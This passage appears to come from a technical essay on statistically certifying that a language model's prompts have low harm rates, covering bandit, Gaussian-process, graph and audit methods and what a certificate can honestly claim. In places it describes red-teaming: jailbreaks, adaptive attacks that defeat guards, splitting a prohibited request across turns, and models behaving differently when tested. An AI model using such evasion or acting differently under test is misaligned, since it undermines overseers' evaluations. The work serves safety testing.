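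APT's own guarantee can't serve as a certificate because it depends on the complexity, and therefore on the true harm rates. It is also very loose. For the three prompts above, it requires about 250,000 tries to reach 95% confidence, although 300 tries on Y would leave only about a 4% chance that its observed rate falls on the wrong side of the threshold. A tester could use APT to choose the prompts and a confidence sequence to certify each one, which takes 305 clean tries per prompt, or 305,000 calls. Fixing the number of tries in advance and using exact binomial bounds, like those Nazeri and colleagues use for single prompts, reduces the total to 194,000.

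Those budgets let the tester certify whichever prompts pass and leave out the rest. A tester who agrees in advance to certify either the whole pool or nothing needs only 59 harmless responses per prompt, or 59,000 calls. For that certificate to be wrong, a prompt with a harm rate above 5% would have to give 59 harmless responses in a row, which has less than a 5% chance, and additional unsafe prompts only make it less likely that the whole pool passes. However, a single harmful response from any prompt means the tester can certify nothing. If every prompt had a harm rate of 0.1%, the 59,000 calls would produce about 59 harmful responses.

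### Certifying group averages

Certifying average harm rates takes far fewer calls than certifying each prompt, and still requires no assumption about similarity between prompts. The tester divides the pool into groups, such as topics or templates, and picks a prompt at random from the group for each call. With 50 groups of 20 prompts, 135 calls per group (6,750 in total) with no harmful response are enough to certify that every group's average harm rate is below 5%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any group.

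In the earlier example, the same number of calls certified every prompt because all the prompts in a group had identical harm rates. If the rates within a group differ, the results certify only the group's average.

An average can hide a very unsafe prompt. If a topic has 90 prompts, and one has a harm rate of 90% while the rest have a rate of zero, the average is 1%. That is below a 5% threshold for averages, so the topic should pass, and its chance of giving 135 clean tries in a row is 0.99¹³⁵, or about 26%.

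*Lumos* shows that an average can hide large differences between real prompts. In one experiment, it combined each of ten prompts with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks and calculated bounds on the probability of a safe response. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average probability was between 52% and 76%, but the probability was at least 75% for six prompts and at most 21% for three.

A low enough average does limit the harm rate of every prompt in the group. If one of 20 prompts had a harm rate above 5%, the group's average would be above 5%/20 = 0.25%. Ruling out an average that high takes 2,760 tries per group with no harmful responses, or 138,000 calls for all 50 groups. Testing the 1,000 prompts separately takes 194,000 calls. Grouping takes fewer because the tester divides the error probability among 50 groups instead of 1,000 prompts, but any group that produces a harmful response needs more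 testing.

### Allowing a limited error in the model

A tester can keep the Gaussian process but stop assuming that it is exactly right. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume only that the true function is close to a smooth one. In red-teaming terms, there is some function f̃, with a norm of at most B under the kernel, that satisfies

|f(x) − f̃(x)| ≤ ζ for every prompt x

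The number ζ (zeta) is the largest error that the smooth model makes anywhere in the pool. More tries don't average this error out the way they average out noise, since every measurement of a prompt contains the same error. The confidence bounds therefore have to be wider. After t measurements with noise σ, the half-width for f̃ becomes

(√βₜ + ζ√t / σ) × σₜ(x)

and f itself can be a further ζ away.

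Suppose the model treats the 20 prompts in each of the 50 groups as identical, and the tester makes ten measurements of 100 tries in each group. With noise of 2 points and a prior standard deviation of 3 points, the posterior standard deviation is 0.62 points. If ζ is half a point, the extra term adds 0.5 × √500 / 2 × 0.62 = 3.5 points on each side, which is far too much for a 5% threshold.

That formula covers the worst case for any kernel, but a direct calculation gives a tighter bound here. A predicted rate is a weighted sum of measurements, and in this example the weights add to 0.96. Errors of at most ζ in the measurements can shift the prediction by at most 0.96ζ, or about half a point. Adding the ζ between f̃ and f brings the total to about 1 point.

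Mason, Camilleri and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation*, apply the same assumption to level set estimation. In each round, their algorithm, MELK, spreads measurements over the pool to minimize the largest uncertainty among the unclassified inputs. It then classifies the inputs whose predicted values are far enough from the threshold, halves the required distance and starts again. MELK returns every input that it has not classified as below the threshold, so unclassified prompts would count as unsafe, which suits red teaming.

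Because of ζ, the margin can't shrink to zero. With 50 groups and no regularization, the smallest margin in MELK's guarantee works out as

4ζ × (2 + √k)

where k is the number of groups whose rates are within that margin of the threshold. This is 12ζ if one group is that close and 36ζ if all 50 are. To guarantee a margin of 1 point even in the easier case, the harm rates in a group would have to stay within 0.08 points of a common value.

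Mason and colleagues did not test this protection in their main experiment. They drew the function from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithms assumed, and replaced their theoretical intervals with the predicted value plus or minus three posterior standard deviations.

The tester can avoid these large constants for simple groups. If the harm rate of every prompt in a group is within ζ of a common value, any two rates differ by at most 2ζ. If one prompt were above 5%, all 20 would therefore be above 5% minus 2ζ, so the tester only has to rule out that all 20 exceed this lower rate.

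| ζ (points) | Rate to rule out | Clean tries per group | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 135 | 6,750 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 170 | 8,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 227 | 11,350 |
| 2 | 1% | 688 | 34,400 |
| 2.5 or more | 0% | impossible | impossible |

Small differences within a group have little effect, but once ζ reaches half the threshold, the tester can't use results on one prompt to certify another, however many calls they make.

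### Can a tester estimate ζ?

For prompts, ζ is probably far above 2.5 points. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, about 10% of the requests that GPT-4o mini responded to safely got an unsafe response when reworded. If those labels reflect harm rates of 0% and 100%, a kernel that treats the two wordings as identical has a ζ of 50 points. In the earlier example, the kernel cleared an untested prompt with a harm rate of 90% because its neighbour's rate was zero. That kernel would need a ζ of about 45 points to be valid.

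A sample of prompts can show that ζ is large but not that it is small, because ζ is the largest error in the whole pool. Even if the harm rates within each of 100 pairs of similar prompts differ by at most 3 points, those in the next pair could differ by 90. The tester can make ζ smaller by allowing a rougher function with a larger norm. Bogunovic and Krause note that with some common kernels, ζ can be made arbitrarily small for any continuous function if B is large enough, but the tester doesn't know how large B must be.

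Bogunovic and Krause have an algorithm that finds high-value inputs without knowing ζ. Its guarantee limits the total shortfall relative to always choosing the best input. Its confidence bounds may be invalid, and it may discard the best input, but the proof shows that it keeps one nearly as good. That is enough for optimization, whereas a certificate needs valid bounds for every prompt on the safe list.

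Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, prove a guarantee that holds however wrong the model is. Their algorithm looks for the test that should most enlarge the region it can classify as above the threshold. This rule alone could keep testing the same inputs forever, so the algorithm also gives every input a small bonus proportional to its standard deviation. Because it classifies inputs only at the end, it could, unlike LSE, return to a prompt that the model had wrongly treated as safe. But the guarantee is asymptotic, which means it covers only what happens as the number of tests grows without limit, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

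### Classifying instead of predicting rates

A smooth model fits poorly if harm rates jump between very low and very high values. The tester could instead record only which side of the threshold each prompt is on and look for a boundary between the two groups. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso take this approach in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*.

They use a support vector machine, a standard classification method that separates two groups of points with as wide a gap as possible. After N tests with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it calculates

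g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

and predicts the label of a new point x from the sign of g(x). The fitting procedure chooses the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Most of the weights are zero, because only points near the boundary affect where it lies.

To choose new tests, the algorithm simulates a particle that moves through the input space and is pushed back whenever it drifts away from the estimated boundary. The particle has momentum, so it travels far along the boundary instead of staying near one spot. From about 2,000 points along its path, the algorithm picks a small batch that are far apart, tests them and fits the boundary again.

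The engineers compared this with the straddle rule on simulations whose outputs jump. One simulated a ball rolling over a surface with two dips, with three settings that determine which dip it ends up in. The straddle rule did well at first but never reached an F1 score of 97% within 250 simulations, while the classification methods did. On a model of a genetic switch with four settings, the straddle rule did not reach 95% in any of 200 runs. The new method was the only one to reach 99% in more than a negligible share of runs.

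These results support the idea that classification handles jumps more easily, but the method is still far from able to certify prompts. The accuracy tests went up to six dimensions, while text embeddings have hundreds. The simulations were deterministic, and the engineers leave noisy outputs to future work. For prompts with harm rates near 0 or 100%, a few dozen tries would give fairly reliable labels. Labelling 250 safe prompts from 59 harmless responses each would take 14,750 calls.

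The support vector machine still relies on a kernel. It doesn't assume that harm rates change gradually, but it does assume that prompts on the same side of the threshold lie together, so it would probably misclassify an untested unsafe prompt surrounded by safe ones. The engineers warn that their algorithm refines a boundary it has already found and may never discover a separate region. Their F1 scores don't give an error probability for the complete list.

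### Similarity graphs and string kernels

Another option is to replace the embedding. *Thresholding Graph Bandits with GrAPL* (LeJeune, Dasarathy and Baraniuk, 2019) represents similarity as a graph, where each arm is a point and a line connects two arms that should have similar averages. A red team could link prompts that share a template, or prompts that older models answered similarly, which is the idea behind ProEval's score features. It could also leave a request and its negation unlinked, even if their embeddings are almost identical.

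The algorithm, GrAPL, estimates all the rates together. It looks for rates that fit the results while keeping this sum small:

Σ wᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

The sum is over all linked pairs, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of each link. GrAPL then chooses the next test with almost the same rule as APT, using the estimated rates instead of the observed ones.

If the graph consists of 50 separate groups of prompts with identical rates inside each group, the number of tries depends mostly on the number of groups rather than on the total of 1,000 prompts. Results on one prompt give no information about prompts in unconnected parts of the graph, so a tester can leave out doubtful links but will then need more calls.

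A wrong link in the graph is as dangerous as a wrong kernel because, as LeJeune and colleagues point out, their estimate matches that of a Gaussian model whose correlations come from the graph. Their guarantee also requires the rates to be smooth enough on the graph, so the tester again needs a bound on an unknown norm.

In an experiment with 1,000 arms in two communities of 500, the methods that used the graph found the correct lists much faster than APT. A harder experiment also had 1,000 arms, with yes-or-no outcomes and a threshold of 50%. With the best settings, GrAPL was only slightly better than choosing arms at random and estimating their averages with the same graph, but it was less sensitive to poor settings.

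LeJeune and colleagues also used the links between 1,222 political blogs to classify each one as conservative or liberal. After checking about 400 blogs, GrAPL had reduced the error to 1%, which still left about 12 blogs misclassified. Random selection usually needed to check more than 1,000 to reach the same error.

String kernels compare the text directly by counting the sequences of letters or words that two prompts share. One simple version counts pairs of neighbouring words. "How to prevent a fire" and "how to start a fire" each have four such pairs and share two of them, for a similarity of 0.5. "Ways of stopping a blaze" shares none with either, so its similarity to both is zero. This kernel therefore rates the opposite requests as more similar than the paraphrases. Missing a paraphrase only leads to extra calls, but linking opposite requests can put an unsafe prompt on the safe list.

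A string kernel might work better if it gave more weight to words that affect whether a model refuses, like those Zhang and colleagues scored, but the red team would have to set the weights separately for each model.

### Auditing the safe list

A red team can check the safe list, whatever method produced it, by running new tests on prompts chosen at random from the list. This check doesn't depend on the kernel, and it gives an upper bound on the share of the list that is misclassified.

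Suppose the safe list has 960 prompts. The tester picks 100 at random and tries each one 59 times. If a share q of the list has harm rates above 5%, each pick has a probability q of being unsafe, and an unsafe prompt has at least a 95% chance of producing a harmful response in 59 tries. The probability that the whole audit is clean is therefore at most

(1 − 0.95q)¹⁰⁰

The probability of a clean audit falls to 5% when q, the fraction of unsafe prompts, is 3.1%. After a clean audit, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 29 of the 960 prompts are unsafe. The audit takes 5,900 calls.

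Some safe prompts will also produce a harmful response. To settle those cases, the tester can use a confidence sequence for each audited prompt from the start, which takes 158 tries without a harmful response instead of 59. If 2 of the 100 prompts then turn out to be unsafe, the limit rises to about 6.5% of the list, or 62 prompts.

The tester can get a stronger result by picking a new random prompt from the safe list for each of the 5,900 calls. If every response is harmless, the list's average harm rate is below 0.051% with 95% confidence. The average would be higher than this if more than 0.051/5, or about 1%, of the prompts had harm rates above 5%. This reduces the limit on such prompts from 29 to 9. However, harmful responses from prompts with harm rates below 5% also raise the limit. If every prompt on the list had a harm rate of 0.1%, the tester would expect about six harmful responses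 in 5,900 calls, and six would raise the limit to 38.

Prompts with very high harm rates take far fewer calls to catch. Running each of the 960 prompts twice, for 1,920 calls in total, gives a 99% chance of exposing any given prompt with a harm rate of 90%. Since wrong kernels are most dangerous when harm rates jump from one extreme to the other, a red team should probably test every prompt at least twice before putting it on the safe list.

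*BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying language models, takes a similar approach. It draws 300 random prompts per task from a distribution, checks whether each is risky, and calculates bounds on the risky share of the whole distribution. For each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy task were risky, with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% reduced these lower bounds by only one or two percentage points.

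*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) also aims for a guarantee about a share of prompts. Its method predicts a minimum number of samples before each prompt's first unsafe response, and is meant to be correct for 90% of prompts. In a pool of 1,000 prompts, about 100 could still produce an unsafe response sooner than predicted.

An audit result also covers only the list before the audit. If the tester removes two unsafe prompts found in the sample, the other unsafe prompts remain in the list. Redrawing the sample until it contains no unsafe prompts would be another form of peeking, so a second audit needs its own share of the error probability.

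### Comparing the remedies

The costs in this table assume that every response is harmless. The group rows use 50 groups of 20 prompts.

| Remedy | Assumption about harm rates | What the results support | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, number fixed in advance | None | Each prompt that passes is below 5% | 194,000 |
| Separate tests, all or nothing | None | All 1,000 prompts are below 5% | 59,000 |
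| Group averages | None | Each group's average is below 5% | 6,750 |
| Limited model error, ζ = 1 point | Every prompt is within 1 point of its group's common rate | Every prompt is below 5% | 11,350 |
| Support vector machine, 250 labels | Prompts on the same side of the threshold lie together | A predicted list with no error probability | 14,750 |
| Similarity graph | Linked prompts have the same rate | Every prompt is below 5%, if the links are right | 6,750 |
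| Audit of 100 prompts | None | At most 29 of the 960 prompts on the safe list are above 5% | 5,900 |
| Audit spread over the safe list | None | At most 9 of the 960 are above 5% | 5,900 |

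## From a tested pool to prompts nobody tested

Suppose a tester has correctly classified all 10,000 prompts in a pool as safe. The next prompt a user types is probably not in the pool, and the classification doesn't rule out that its harm rate is 90%. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider confidence intervals because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that population.

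A tester can extend results from the pool to untested prompts in two ways. The first is to assume that similar prompts have similar harm rates, so a prompt surrounded by safe ones is probably safe too. Small changes in wording break this assumption as easily outside the pool as inside it. The second is to draw the pool at random from a stated distribution, such as a month of a chatbot's traffic, which requires no assumption about which prompts are alike.

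### What a random pool can show

Let q be the unsafe share of the distribution, with each prompt weighted by how often users send it. As with a clean record from a single prompt, N independent draws are all safe with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, and the largest share that still has a 5% chance of producing an entirely safe pool is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 10,000 prompts, this is 0.03%. Doctors know the formula as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to remember it whenever they see a complication rate of zero.

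A service that receives a million prompts a day from the same distribution could still get about 300 unsafe ones daily. The last column of this table shows how much sampling is needed to certify each prompt in the pool separately, with a 5% error probability for the whole pool, if none of the sampled responses are harmful.

| Prompts in the pool, all safe | Upper limit on the unsafe share | Unsafe prompts per million | Calls |
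|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 194,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 2.4 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 28 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 | 328 million |

"Unsafe" here still means a harm rate above 5%. The 300 unsafe prompts would produce at least 15 harmful responses a day on average, but the safe prompts could produce about 49,000 if they all had harm rates of 4.9%. A developer who cares about the total number of harmful responses needs a bound on the average harm rate or a much lower threshold.

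The limits in the table also assume that the classification of the pool is correct. The classification has its own error probability, δ, which the tester must add to the 5% chance of an unrepresentative sample. If δ is also 5%, the total is 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the tester can allow 2.5% for each, which raises the limit for 10,000 prompts only to 0.037%. If the classification has a margin of 1 percentage point, the limit applies to prompts with harm rates above 6%.

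A pool with some unsafe prompts can still give an upper bound on the unsafe share. If 10 of the 10,000 are unsafe or unresolved, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.17%. *BEAVER* uses the same kind of interval to prove a lower bound on the share of risky prompts, so it counts unresolved prompts as not risky, but for a safety certificate they have to be counted as unsafe.

Control engineers use a version of this argument that needs no threshold. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) shows that a large enough random sample contains a value that only a small share of the whole space exceeds. If the highest harm rate in the pool of 10,000 is 3.1%, then with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of the distribution has a higher one. The tester can therefore set the threshold after seeing the results.

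A tester who only needs an upper bound on the unsafe share doesn't have to certify every prompt. If the tester samples 59 responses to each of the 10,000 prompts and all are harmless, the same calculation as for the held-out audit gives an upper bound of 0.032%, with a total error probability of 5%. This takes 590,000 calls instead of 2.4 million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to see further into the tail by extrapolating. They estimate each test prompt's probability p of producing the harmful output and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

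log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for planning, but those of the worst prompt were too low about a third of the time. The method also gives no error probability for a certificate.

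### Drawing the pool before testing

LSE uses earlier results to choose its next test, which would normally bias a random sample. It doesn't here because the number of unsafe prompts in the pool is fixed once the tester draws the pool. The tester can start with the most suspicious prompts, or leave most of the pool untested and use a kernel to classify those prompts. The bound on the distribution still holds if the final classification is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. *BEAVER* also draws all its prompts before verifying any.

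The argument fails if test results affect which prompts are in the pool. A tester can't replace unsafe prompts with new draws or add variations of successful attacks. A developer who retrains the model to refuse the 10 unsafe prompts has to draw a new pool, since the new model may be safe on the old one only because of that training. The draws also have to be independent, so ten messages from one conversation don't count as ten draws.

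A language model can generate a random pool of prompts if it works from fixed instructions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries this way from a single instruction. But a bound computed from such a pool covers only the prompts that generator would write, which may be very different from what people send. ProEval's generated questions, by contrast, depend on earlier results, so they are not a random sample from any fixed distribution.

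Hand-picked prompts are not a random sample either, and they may not represent what their category names suggest. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. They found that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven of the others were borderline and two were harmless. The adult-content prompts included a request for tips on using dating apps.

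### When users' prompts change

Kaur shows that a clean test result does not bound failures in deployment unless the test distribution is linked to the prompts users send, because prompts that are almost absent from the test could make up nearly all of the traffic.

One possible assumption is that no prompt is more than c times as common among users as in the test distribution. The unsafe share among users is then at most c times the share in the test distribution. With c = 3, the 300 unsafe prompts a day could become as many as 900. However, no value of c covers a jailbreak that was absent from the test distribution and later spreads online.

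Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for a sample of users' prompts. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

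The most direct solution is to sample real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They picked user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the replies to estimate average failure rates, but a tester could use the same messages as a pool for certification.

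Changes in what users sent caused fairly small prediction errors. For GPT-5.4, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the test environment had matched the real one perfectly. Differences between the two environments caused much larger errors. For example, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched the web, 21 times as often as predicted.

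The sample left out business accounts, messages with attachments and users who don't share their data, so a certificate based on it would not cover them. Outside testers usually have no access to such traffic. When Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Even large samples miss rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers calculated that they could reliably detect new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of 0.003%. That threshold is about seven times 3/N, because they assumed their audit would need ten examples to detect a new kind and allowed for up to ten new kinds. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

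### Users who search for failures

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model has 10²⁵⁰ possible texts of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even ten sensible choices for each token would give 10⁵⁰ texts, and a pool of 10,000 prompts would contain one in 10⁴⁶ of them. The unsafe share is weighted by how often users send each prompt, so it can stay below a limit of 0.03% even if an enormous number of texts that ordinary users almost never send are unsafe.

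A small share of unsafe prompts gives little protection against a user who searches for them. If 0.03% of prompts in ordinary traffic were unsafe, a user picking from that traffic at random would need about 3,300 attempts on average to hit one. A user who wants a harmful answer starts with a harmful request, sees what the model refuses and rewords it. In the chatbot experiment by Lee and colleagues, the best guided search found failures almost 50 times as often as random inputs did.

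Tests of defences show a similar gap. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that stopped nearly all of a fixed attack failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low failure rates on fixed tests failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks. Its adaptive tests used 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, which probably exaggerates the difference.

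A tester can make a limited claim about users who search for harmful prompts by treating each whole attack as one trial. If 59 independent attacks, each started from scratch, all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the method succeeds less than 5% of the time. Kaur recommends also trying the method on a model known to be unsafe, because the failure of a weak attack proves little. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one. For a harm with a rate of 0.1%, one failure of this attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts that produce no harm. The result covers only that method and budget, and a more skilled or patient attacker may do better.

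### New versions, conversations and tools

A new model version has a new harm-rate function, f, even if users send the same prompts. Williams and colleagues found 11 hateful replies per 100,000 from GPT-5, 38 from GPT-5.1, 18 from GPT-5.2 and 39 from GPT-5.4. Failure rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. A single added sentence can transform a model's behaviour, as in Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, so a certificate should lapse whenever the system prompt changes.

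Long conversations create risks that tests of single prompts don't cover. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes how a user can split a prohibited request into questions that each look harmless. Even if every reply had a 95% chance of being harmless whatever came before it, the guaranteed chance of 20 harmless replies in a row would be only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives a tighter bound from how conversations cluster in embedding space, but its guarantee again depends on embeddings.

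A tester can treat the whole conversation so far as the prompt, as Williams and colleagues did. But the earlier replies come from an older model, and users might have responded differently to the new one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that extending its method to conversations would require a model of how users respond.

When a system uses tools, its behaviour also depends on files, websites and other software. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, with access to the original results, the code and read-only network services. Another model, shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Simulating tools this way makes tests of familiar tasks more realistic, but the tests can't cover a web page that an attacker writes later.

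A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

### Wording a certificate

Published safety results often leave out the numbers a reader needs to interpret them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. In that result, 4 of 328 prompts given to Anthropic's Claude 2 produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But the developers sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader can't work out the rate per response.

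An honest certificate for the pool of 10,000 might read:

> The tester drew a pool of 10,000 user messages at random, each with the conversation before it, from this product's traffic in September 2026, excluding business accounts and messages with attachments. The tester fixed the pool before running any tests. For every message in the pool, the named model version, with the attached system prompt, a temperature of 1 and no tools, has a harm rate below 5% according to the named judge. The probability that this claim is wrong for one or more messages is at most 2.5%. The tester measured each message separately and did not assume that similar messages have similar harm rates. An appendix gives the number of tries and harmful replies for each message. At most 0.037% of the eligible messages in that month's traffic have a harm rate of 5% or more. The probability that either this claim or the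 claim about the pool is wrong is at most 5%. This certificate covers single replies. It does not cover whole conversations, later changes in what users send, or users who search for failures. It lapses if the model, system prompt, settings or tools change.

If the tester used a Gaussian process, the certificate should name the kernel, describe how the tester checked it, and state that the error probabilities hold only if the kernel is right. A summary such as "99.96% safe" would be misleading, because the system could still respond harmfully to almost 5% of the messages.
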